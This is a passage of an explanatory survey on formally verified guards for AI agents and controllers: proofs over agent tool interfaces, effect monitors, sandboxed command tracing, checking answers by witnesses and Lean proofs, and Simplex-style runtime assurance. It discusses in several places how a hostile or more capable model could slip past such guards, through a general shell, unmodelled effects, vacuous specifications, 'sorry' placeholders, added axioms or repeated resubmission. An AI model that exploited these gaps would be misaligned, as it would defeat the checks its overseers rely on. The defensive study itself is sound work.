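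Claude models wrote the specifications and the proofs. Dafny rejects wrong proofs but not wrong specifications, and a model that can see the code might write a specification that only restates what the code does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the step that derives the safety property. They also tried the pipeline with the code visible for comparison.

Each specification had to pass three checks before the final proof. First, it had to parse and type-check. Second, the proof had to fail when the pipeline removed most of its content, because a specification that an empty proof satisfies imposes no requirements. Third, the proof had to fail when a language model inserted a plausible error.

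The pipeline ran four times in total on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to help answer questions. Every path through the workflows passed all the gates. Dafny checked the final proofs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path, and each pipeline run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

The document workflow nevertheless exposed a serious gap. Its sensitive action is reading a document, and the agent should read only approved ones. The template for the safety property had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the model could not see the code, it represented each document read as a tool call, so the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list still restricted what the agent could read.

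When the model could see the code, it found that the workflow had no approved list for tools and left the tool-call field empty throughout. The rule then covered an empty list, so it was true however the workflow behaved. This specification passed all three gates and Dafny accepted the proof, although the rule no longer restricted which documents the agent read. The gates tested whether the proof as a whole had content, but not whether each safety rule applied to anything, and Moon and Varshney propose an additional check for that.

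Two workflows are too few to show how often such failures happen or whether the method scales to frameworks with dozens of action types, which Moon and Varshney name as the next test.

### Contracts over observed effects

David and colleagues begin with a job for which an AI agent that refused every action would be useless. A security firm wants the agent to attack a client's website to find its weaknesses, without attacking anyone else's. The letter of engagement covers the subdomains of example.com and permits at most 10,000 requests. The agent may use only GET and HEAD, the web methods meant for retrieving information. It may not access local files or start other programs, and it may report only to the operator's dashboard.

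An alignment contract turns such a letter into conditions on each effect. The target must be in scope. The kind of effect must be on the allowed list and absent from the forbidden list. Any declared disclosure must go to an approved destination. For each limited resource $r$, the cost of the new effect $e$ plus the cost of the earlier effects $e_1,\dots,e_k$ must stay within the budget $B(r)$:

$$\mathrm{cost}_r(e)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{cost}_r(e_j)\le B(r)$$

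This is the payment rule with as many budgets as the operator wants. Costs are natural numbers by definition, so the negative-payment trick is impossible. The monitor drops every effect that fails a condition, and an induction on the proposed effects shows that the remaining effects always satisfy the contract. David and colleagues checked this proof in the proof assistant Lean.

In their example, the agent requests an admin page on an approved subdomain, and the site redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the original request but blocks the one that would follow the redirect, because the new address is out of scope. Later, a malicious page contains hidden instructions for the agent to send its findings to an outside site. The monitor blocks that request too, whether the agent was deceived or planned the leak itself.

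The guarantee depends on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. Every real effect must correspond to an event that the monitor can detect and can stop before it happens. The event must also describe the effect correctly. Wu and colleagues similarly assume that executing an action does what its verified description states and nothing else.

Whether the assumption holds depends on where the monitor sits. A monitor in the operating system can see which address the agent connects to. If the connection is encrypted, though, it can't see whether the request uses GET or POST, so it can't enforce the letter's restriction on methods. To enforce that restriction, a monitor has to see each request before encryption, for instance inside the tool the agent uses to make web requests.

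The guarantee also depends on what an event records. In the example contract, an event includes the destination and the method but not the path of the page. If the client's site had a badly designed page that deleted an account in response to a GET request, the monitor would allow the agent to open it.

*Containment Verification* is closer to a working system because its proof leads to a program that runs. David and colleagues offer a theory of contracts without enforcement software, but their contracts can express cumulative budgets and restrictions on disclosure. They also prove that any trace that satisfies a stricter contract satisfies the looser one, as long as both count costs and disclosures the same way. A security firm could therefore hold the agent to stricter limits than its client set, without having to prove separately that the agent respects the client's limits.

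### When the model gets better

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true at the modelled interface, because the theorem already covers the worst possible sequence of actions, and a more capable model can only choose from the same sequences. If the model can only make payments, the limit of 10,000 applies equally to a superhuman planner and a random-number generator. The planner may do more harm within the limit, perhaps by working out which approved supplier would return part of the money.

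A model's capability matters outside the interface. Whether a system has complete mediation doesn't depend on which model is running, but an unnoticed gap does no damage until someone or something uses it, and more capable models are likely to be better at finding gaps. The risk from a deployed system may therefore grow as models improve, even though the theorem doesn't change. Moon and Varshney exclude direct network access, runtime bugs and operating system vulnerabilities from the theorem, and they recommend adding a sandbox.

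The guarantee means almost nothing if the allowed actions include a general command shell. Suppose the payment agent gets a second action that runs any command on the company's computer. Every effect still passes through the interface, and the guard's record of approved payments still stays below 10,000. But a command can start a program that looks for the bank credentials and contacts the bank directly, so the theorem no longer limits spending. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this and conclude that the guarantee's strength depends on how narrow the interface is.

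David and colleagues use computability theory to show why inspecting each command before it runs is only a partial remedy. A program can simulate some computation and perform a forbidden action if and only if that computation finishes. A checker that could always determine whether such programs are harmless could also determine whether any computation will finish, which no algorithm can do. A checker that never passes a harmful program must therefore reject some harmless ones. A monitor that observes effects as they happen avoids this problem because it doesn't have to predict them.

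*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies that approach to agents that write software. The system runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that its changes don't affect the real files. It records the command's calls to the operating system and holds outgoing network requests at a local proxy. It then translates the observed behavior into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as copying a file or uploading one. If the policy permits the actions, the changes take effect and the requests go out. Otherwise the system discards both.

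The policy depends on labels that follow the data. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and then tries the same upload command again. The system allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy in Lean, among them that secret data never leaves the local machines. The theorems have the same form as the one about the budget. Starting from a state $S_0$, no permitted sequence of abstract actions $\bar a$, however long, leads to a bad state:

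$$\forall \bar a:\ \neg\,\mathrm{Bad}(\mathrm{exec}(S_0,\bar a))$$

The proofs start from abstract actions, so they hold only if system calls are translated into those actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues did not prove the translation correct, but they made it cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, the system treats data as having flowed between them. They also tested the translation by generating workflows with known data flows, running them with randomly chosen commands, and comparing the results.

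The developers also had an AI agent attack the system on ten tasks. Early versions had gaps, including one involving hard links, which are additional names for the same file. As the developers repaired the gaps it found, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. That is useful evidence about this attacker, but a more capable one might find a gap that it missed. Assurance for the translation therefore again depends on testing, and the claim that model capability makes no difference does not hold there.

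The trusted base is also much larger than a payment guard's. It includes the translation code, the tracing tools, the proxy and the whole operating system kernel. Anderson considered 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too many for complete analysis, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code.

Moving the guard down to system calls also changes which rules it can enforce. Tether's rules concern files, programs and network addresses, and it currently decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated services. On an encrypted connection to a real bank, it could detect the destination but not the amount of a payment, so it could not enforce the budget. To give an agent both a shell and the ability to pay, a company would need to block every connection from the shell to the bank and keep the credentials where no command can reach them. The agent could then pay only through the narrow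 payment action, to which the original proof still applies.

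## When is it enough to check each answer?

The payment guard could check the amount and the payee, but not whether the supplier had delivered the goods. Some tasks can be checked without such outside facts. For example, whether a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$ depends only on the three matrices, so a guard that has them can determine whether the answer is correct before anyone uses it. If checking also takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices, the contract can replace nearly all the trust we would otherwise have to place in the model.

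### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a model claims that $AB=C$, where all three matrices have $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The guard could recompute the product, which takes $n^3$ multiplications by the schoolbook method. Freivalds' test, named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, is much cheaper. The guard draws a random vector $r$, whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares

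$$A(Br)\quad\text{with}\quad Cr$$

With the brackets in this order, the guard multiplies a matrix by a vector three times and never multiplies $A$ by $B$. Each of the three products takes at most $n^2$ multiplications.

If $C$ is correct, the two sides always agree, so the test never causes a *false alarm*, the refusal of an output that would have been safe. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $D=AB-C$ has at least one nonzero entry, $d_{ij}$. The guard accepts only if $Dr$ is zero in every row, and row $i$ is

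$$(Dr)_i=d_{ij}r_j+\sum_{k\neq j}d_{ik}r_k$$

Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by $d_{ij}$, whatever the other entries of $r$ are. The sum therefore can't be zero for both values, so a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most 1/2.

For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

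and suppose the model reports 51 instead of 50. The vectors $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ multiply the wrong column by 0 and miss the error. With $(0,1)$ the guard gets 50 on one side and 51 on the other, and with $(1,1)$ it gets 93 and 94. Two of the four possible vectors expose the mistake.

Each further round with a fresh vector at least halves the chance of missing an error. After 20 rounds, that chance is at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. For $n=10{,}000$, 20 rounds take at most 6 billion multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a trillion and Strassen's method, a faster way to multiply large matrices, takes about 170 billion. Below $n=60$, recomputing takes fewer multiplications than 20 rounds.

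This probability comes from the guard's random choice of $r$, whereas the failure rates that testers estimate depend on which inputs come up and how the model behaves on them. The bound therefore holds for every wrong $C$, including one that a hostile model produced to pass the check. But the model has to commit to $C$ before the guard draws $r$. If the model had access to $r = (1,0)$ beforehand, it could put any errors in the second column and still pass.

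The bound also applies only to a single attempt. A model that may resubmit until something passes would have about a 61% chance of getting a wrong answer through 20 rounds within a million attempts. Using 40 rounds reduces this to below one in a million but doubles the computation per check. The arithmetic must be exact, too. With rounded decimals, the two sides can differ slightly even when $C$ is right, so the guard needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance can pass.

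### Answers that come with evidence

Few problems have such a convenient test, but a guard can often check an answer with little computation if the producer has to send evidence with it. A *certifying algorithm* returns an answer together with a witness, extra information that makes the answer easy to check.

Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. The guard can confirm by division that 21 divides both numbers, but 7 would pass that check as well. The model therefore also has to supply two multipliers, here 7 and −3, such that

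$$7\times 462-3\times 1{,}071=21$$

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides the left side, so it divides 21. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 21. The guard has established this with a few multiplications and divisions, without searching for divisors or using any information about how the model found the multipliers.

Some claims have much shorter witnesses than others. If a model is used to show that a school timetable without clashes exists, the timetable is the witness. A proof that none exists has to rule out every possible timetable, and even the shortest such proof may be enormous. The sorting-network result mentioned earlier is of this harder kind, because it rules out every smaller network.

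*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula developed in the 1990s, applies the idea to untrusted programs. For example, an operating system might let outsiders install small programs that filter network traffic. These run inside the core of the system, where a stray memory access could crash the machine. The host publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a filter may read only the packet it is filtering. The producer supplies the filter and a proof that it follows the policy.

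The host reads the filter and derives for itself a formula whose truth would imply that the filter obeys the policy. If the filter reads position $i$ of a packet of length $m$, for example, the formula requires $0\le i<m$ at that point. The checker then tests whether the supplied proof proves that formula. If it does, the filter can run at full speed with no checks on its memory accesses. If an attacker alters the filter on its way to the host, the host derives the formula from the altered version, so the old proof either fails or shows that the altered filter is safe too. The guarantee covers only the policy, so a filter that passes may still discard the wrong packets.

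*Translation validation* deals with compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a machine. Proving that a compiler translates every program correctly is a very large job, and developers keep changing compilers. A validator instead looks at one translation at a time. Given a source program $S$ and its translation $T$, it tries to prove

$$\forall x:\ S(x)=T(x)$$

If the compiler replaced a multiplication by 8 with a shift of three binary places, the validator would have to prove that both give the same result for every number the machine can hold. The compiler only has to supply the translation, although hints about what it changed make the proof easier to find. A proof establishes that this translation is faithful, but the next one needs its own proof. Because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, a validator must sometimes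 reject a correct translation. The system can then use an unoptimised one instead. The same check would work for a language model that rewrites code to make it faster.

### Proofs from any source

A proof assistant such as Lean extends this kind of checking to most of mathematics. The user states a theorem in a formal language, and a proof is a complete record of steps that each follow a fixed rule. One rule allows the step from "$P$" and "$P$ implies $Q$" to "$Q$". A small program called the kernel checks every step, whether a person found the proof with the help of much larger programs or a language model wrote it. A bug or deception in the software that produced a proof can cause the kernel to reject it, but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem as long as the kernel itself is sound.

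A model might try to get a proof accepted by bypassing the kernel's check. Lean lets users leave parts of a proof unfinished with the placeholder "sorry". It also lets them add axioms, and an axiom that asserts the theorem makes the proof trivial. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance check that blocks both methods. The model may fill in only the proof, and the statement and surrounding code must stay identical byte for byte. Lean must also report that the proof uses no axioms beyond its three standard ones, which excludes "sorry" as well. In the paper's main run, every accepted proof then had to pass again in a clean copy of the project.

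In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems.

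The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about those without a Lean proof, which make up more than half.

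Lean's kernel rejects a proof at the first step that doesn't follow, whereas a wrong sign in an ordinary manuscript stays there until a reader notices it. To accept a formalised result, mathematicians only have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but they have to follow the whole argument for each of the hundreds of unformalised ones. Anyone who relies on the unformalised results before experts have read them is trusting the model, which makes this a case of direct deployment. Three withdrawals in a day don't give an error rate for either group, so we can't tell from the release how many errors Lean prevented.

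Formalising a proof may add little to the time needed to find it. OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 on formalising and verifying it, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. But when the company made a claim in October about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This meant that nobody outside could check the proof.

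### Verified programs written by models

Models can also write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification. Results have improved quickly, but the published success rates come from very different tasks. The table starts with the 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. The remaining rows cover VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark of competitive-programming problems. Verus checks such proofs for Rust programs, much as Dafny does for programs written in the Dafny language.

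| Benchmark and system | What the model had to write | Tasks | Tries per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 benchmark, Dafny | Program and proof | 2,334 | 5–10 | 67.5% (best model), 82.2% (any of nine) |
| 2025 benchmark, Verus | Program and proof | 2,166 | 5–10 | 30.9% (best model), 44.3% (any of nine) |
| 2025 benchmark, Lean | Program and proof | 2,361 | 5–10 | 17.9% (best model), 26.8% (any of nine) |
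| VeriContest, Verus | Proof only | 946 | 1 | 13.95% (GPT-5.5) |
| VeriContest, Verus | Specification, program and proof | 946 | 1 | 5.29% (GPT-5.5) |
| VeriContest, Lean | Proof only | 1,007 | up to 40 | 100% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| VeriContest, Verus, 50 longest proofs | Proof only | 50 | up to 10 | 98% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The higher rates for the 2025 benchmark count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. That is a fair measure of what a wrapper could deliver, since the guard can check answers from all nine, but no single model came close to those rates. Bursuc and colleagues also tried an older benchmark of 782 Dafny programs in which the code is given and only the proof is missing. The best single-model success rate on that benchmark rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

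The jump on VeriContest from 14% to 100% has several causes. Serbanuta and colleagues used a newer model, let it revise its proofs after feedback from Lean, and gave it tools and worked examples. They also translated the Rust programs into Lean. The last row suggests that the move to Lean was not essential. The same model, using the benchmark's own Verus set-up, proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs within ten tries, though only 18 on the first try. It might have remembered some of those proofs, because the reference proofs had been public since May. It could not have remembered Lean proofs of these theorems, because none existed.

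Serbanuta and colleagues tested their own company's product, which would normally be a reason for caution. This matters less for the Lean proofs, because anyone with the files can check them by running Lean. But a pass from Verus is the result of an automatic solver, and nobody can recheck it outside Verus.

The median proof cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes. Since acceptance doesn't depend on which model wrote a proof, a developer can try a cheap, unreliable model first. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna attempted all 1,325 of the benchmark's theorems and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the other 179. The recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643, although some of Luna's sessions left no record of their cost.

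These programs are small. Solutions in the 2025 benchmark are typically under 100 lines long, and VeriContest consists of puzzles with precise descriptions. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their result applies to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, so the verifier correctly accepts the proof, even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 when given 5, 3 and 7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and measures how much the word "verified" meant in two systems that generate code.

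One was a reproduction, with Claude Opus 4.7, of an earlier system that uses Dafny as an intermediate language. On a set of simple Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% contained no requirement on the output, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification. The 1.9% figure is a crude measure, since a meaningful requirement can be written without referring to another definition. But if a program states no requirement on its output, Dafny has not proved that its answer is right, only other properties, such as that the program terminates. The program's examples of correct behaviour were assumptions, which Dafny did not prove. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric more than the system, whose prompt never asked for such requirements.

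Their own system requires every program to refer to its specification. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 14.82% on part of VeriContest. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but faulty translation into Rust or wrong tests could have the same effect. The figures could also understate how many specifications are weak, because a correct or lucky program can pass every test even when its specification would have allowed an incorrect one.

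Bursuc and colleagues estimated this more directly. Besides their spot check of translated specifications, they inspected five randomly chosen successes for each source and language, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. These rates apply to solved tasks, which tend to include more weak specifications because those are easier to satisfy. For example, if 5% of all specifications are too weak, and a model proves all of those but only 30% of the sound ones, about 15% of its accepted proofs are for weak specifications. As models prove more of the sound specifications, this share falls towards 5%, but it can't fall further unless somebody improves the specifications.

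When models write the specifications, the rates can be much worse. GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable specification for 48.31% of the VeriContest problems on a single try. The benchmark grades a specification mainly by running it on examples, where it must accept correct outputs and reject deliberately altered ones. This test would catch the requirement that the maximum be at least 0, which accepts wrong answers, but it would miss any gap that the examples don't expose.

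Serbanuta and colleagues had an easier job, since they only needed to restate existing specifications for their own tool. They confirmed 658 of 1,007 on the benchmark's examples. A model reviewed most of the others, and they found none that was wrong or weakened, but in two groups totalling 178 specifications the review covered only 20 from each. They also had to check that the Lean programs matched the Rust programs they stood for, so they ran 105 of them on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement. These tests are good evidence, but a translation validator would have had to prove the match for all inputs.

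A specification can also be correct but omit something that matters. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming tasks. When its developers compiled the 52 programs to Python and ran them on the original tests, only six passed. Forty-four ran out of time and two ran out of memory. The proofs covered what each program returns, but not how long it takes.

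The product of two matrices has only one correct value, so a model can't pass Freivalds' test with a harmful answer, apart from the tiny chance that the test misses an error. A theorem may have many proofs, but any of them will do. Many programs can satisfy the same specification, however, and the model chooses which one to deliver. A hostile model could choose the slowest, or one that behaves badly in a way the specification doesn't mention. Checking each answer is therefore a much stronger safeguard for calculations and proofs than for programs, unless the specification covers everything that matters about the program's behavior.

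OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for the kernel to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of OpenAI's paper. In Lemma 8.6, for example, OpenAI's paper has a stronger estimate than the one Lean checked. The kernel's acceptance of the Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

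According to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician whose team found the mismatch, still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who only want to know whether the problem is solved can check the main statement in Lean and the definitions behind it. Those who want to use the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 in their own work still need a proof of it.

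## How are AI controllers of vehicles and machines kept within safe limits?

Unlike a proof, which can be held until the checker finishes, a car keeps moving while its guard checks the model's command. Guards for moving machines therefore check whether a simpler controller could still bring the machine to safety after it carries out the command.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha's Simplex architecture applies the idea behind his sorter to machines. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the machine, and a simple baseline controller that engineers have proved safe serves as the fallback. A decision module chooses between them at regular intervals.

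The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. Its normal controller is complex software developed for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions the older control laws can handle.

Knowing when to switch is hard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues therefore call a state recoverable only if the baseline controller could take over from that state and keep the machine safe forever. The *recoverable region* is the set of all such states. The definition has no time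 limit because nobody can say in general how long the baseline controller needs to overcome the machine's momentum.

Suppose the decision module runs every $\Delta t$ seconds. It reads the machine's state and the advanced controller's command, then computes two sets. $R_{\le\Delta t}$ contains every state the machine could pass through before the next check, and $R_{=\Delta t}$ contains every state it could be in at the next check. The command stands only if

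$$R_{\le\Delta t}\cap \mathrm{Unsafe}=\varnothing\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{=\Delta t}\subseteq \mathrm{Recoverable}$$

Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

The safety proof is an induction, like the one for the payment guard. Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state at one check. If both conditions hold, it stays safe until the next check and is still recoverable then. If either condition fails, the baseline controller takes over while the machine is in a recoverable state, which by definition is early enough to keep it safe. The proof holds for any advanced controller, provided that the predictions cover everything the machine can do and the hardware works.

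To find a recoverable region, Yang and colleagues look for a *barrier certificate*. This is a function $B$ of the machine's state that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the baseline controller is driving. Since $B$ can't rise above zero under that controller, the machine can't reach an unsafe state from any starting state. They search for $B$ with an optimisation program that sometimes returns wrong answers, so they check the result with a separate solver.

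### A guard for the brakes

The recoverable region of a car approaching a stationary obstacle is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the car's speed. The guard checks every $\tau$ seconds, the car can accelerate by at most $a$, and the brakes can always slow it by at least $b$. The guard lets the model's command through only if

$$d\ \ge\ v\tau+\frac{a\tau^2}{2}+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

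The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the next check if it accelerates as hard as it can. The car's speed is then $v+a\tau$, and the last term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. If the condition fails, the fallback applies the brakes.

With $v=20$ m/s (72 km/h), $\tau=0.1$ s, $a=3$ m/s² and $b=6$ m/s², the terms are 2 m, 0.015 m and 34.3 m, so the guard needs about 36.4 m. The brakes alone need 33.3 m to stop the car. Between 33.3 and 36.4 m, the brakes can still prevent a collision, but the guard has to act because the model could use up the remaining margin before the next check.

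On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s², which raises the required distance to about 70.7 m. A guard that still assumes 6 m/s² would let the model accelerate 36.4 m from the obstacle. Even if the car braked fully from the next check onwards, it would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s (roughly 50 km/h). The guard's code would be correct and its proof valid, but the proof would assume stronger braking than the car has on a wet road.

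If designers built in the wet-road figure permanently, the guard would be safe on both surfaces, but on a dry road it would raise false alarms, braking up to 34 m earlier than necessary. They could instead have the car estimate its braking power as it drives. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes guards of this general kind. Their safety proofs leave certain bounds open, and their software infers those bounds from measurements during operation. This can remove some false alarms, but it adds the inference to the trusted base.

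The formula leaves out other things a real guard needs. If the distance sensor can read 2 m too long, the threshold has to rise by 2 m. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels about another 10 m at this speed. If the obstacle is moving, the guard must predict where it will be, which is much harder to bound than how far the car's own engine can move the car.

### Changing commands instead of switching

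A Simplex switch is abrupt, because it leaves the model in full control until the last safe moment and then removes it entirely. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as

$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set}\\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the model's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ the backup's and $u_{\text{act}}$ the one the machine executes.

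A *control barrier function* makes smaller corrections possible. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge (the opposite sign convention from $B$). The guard picks the command closest to the model's that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The machine may approach the edge, but only more and more slowly, so $h$ never falls below zero.

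For the car, $h=d$. The distance shrinks at rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v\le\alpha d$. With $\alpha=0.2$ per second, the car may travel at 20 m/s when it is 100 m from the obstacle, 10 m/s at 50 m and 2 m/s at 10 m. A car arriving at 20 m/s starts to slow at 100 m and never brakes harder than 4 m/s². The switching guard would not act until about 36 m and would then brake at 6 m/s². Passengers would prefer the gentler version, though it interferes much earlier.

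This choice of $h$ can also require harder braking than the car is capable of. Following the same limit from 40 m/s, the car would need to brake at 8 m/s², which its brakes can't do. The guarantee holds only if some available command always satisfies the condition, so designers have to account for the machine's physical limits when they choose $h$ and $\alpha$.

A *shield*, in the usual sense, works on systems that move in discrete steps. Before each step, it removes the actions that could lead to a violation of a safety rule, and the model chooses among the rest. Software can compute the shield from the rule and a description of the machine. One method treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game and permits an action only if the machine can stay safe whatever the opponent does. Probabilistic shields permit an action if the estimated risk of a violation is below a threshold. *An adaptive,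 provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) uses "shield" more broadly, for any component that directly alters a controller's output, including those built from barrier functions.

### A fallback that nobody has proved safe

The original Simplex design needs a proven baseline controller, which many machines with nonlinear dynamics have no direct way to get. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines run by computers). Their wrapper checks each backup plan when it needs one, so the controller that produced the plan doesn't have to be trusted.

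At every step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The baseline controller, which may now be another neural network, extends that command into a plan that ends in a state the machine can safely maintain. For example, a car might pull over and stop, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that don't intersect. The decision module simulates the plan to check that it is safe. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan, and the machine carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored plan.

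The invariant is that the stored plan is always safe from the machine's current state. It holds at the start because the designers supply a safe first plan. It continues to hold because a new plan replaces the old one only if it passes the decision module's check, and after the machine carries out one step of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. Both controllers can therefore be wrong at once without causing a violation. The decision module, the first plan and the description of how the machine moves must still be trusted. If the behaviour of the machine or its surroundings is uncertain, the decision module has to compute every state the machine could reach under the plan, because a single simulation covers only one possible outcome.

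A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It shows that the advanced controller's commands always take effect if three conditions hold: the advanced controller never gives a command that rules out a safe plan, the baseline controller finds a plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

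Their main test put simulated F-16s on courses that crossed at one point. The baseline controller used collision-avoidance networks from the ACAS Xu family, which verification tools handled well in the competition described earlier. The tools' proofs cover single outputs of a network but don't show that aircraft following a long series of outputs will miss each other. The networks were also designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the wrapper, which required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet.

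With four aircraft, both the networks alone and the wrapped version were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the wrapped version let them get as close as 1,600 feet and disturbed their routes much less. With 15 aircraft, the wrapped version kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and they ended up flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

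Simulation speed is a problem when there are many aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft in that test needed almost a minute to reach the crossing point. A real system would need faster or parallel computation. Without it, the wrapper would keep using stored plans, and the aircraft would circle safely without making progress.

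### How often guards intervene

Maderbacher and colleagues counted interventions for a simulated racing car. Their system starts with a small region proven recoverable, or none at all, and tries to extend it whenever the advanced controller is about to leave it. Each time, it tries to prove that a whole box of states around the new state is safe. Larger boxes mean fewer proofs, but a single unsafe state in a box makes the proof fail, and then the baseline controller has to take over.

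Over 15,000 control cycles, or 7.5 laps, the baseline controller took over 123 times (0.8% of cycles) with the smallest boxes and 268 times (1.8%) with the largest. Most of the additional takeovers were probably false alarms, since smaller boxes would have let the car continue. The simulated car was a point that could change speed instantly, so the rates would differ for a real car.

Other experiments use shields in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model had to cross a small grid without slipping into lava. With shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the model earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell into the lava throughout training. In a second environment, where an adversary chased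 the model, the unshielded model never learned to escape and its rewards stayed low.

A shield can therefore improve performance as well as safety, because the model doesn't have to learn about every danger by running into it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar for models that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. At every dataset size, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes with a shield was better than the overall average without one. With plenty of data, the two approaches performed equally well, so the shield didn't rule out near-optimal behaviour in these benchmarks.

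Keeping a controller safe is harder when the shield also has to learn the risks from data. Suppose an action has caused no falls in ten tries. The most likely estimate of its risk is zero, but at 95% confidence the risk could be as high as 26%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a shield that used only the most likely estimates. This shield often allowed high rewards, but it had no safety guarantee and could be unsafe. Shields that allow for the uncertainty are more cautious. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a shield led to about as many violations in most environments as one with perfect knowledge of the risks. In several environments, rewards dropped after the system updated the shield, then recovered as the model adapted. A controller trained with one shield may therefore do worse for a while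 under a better one.

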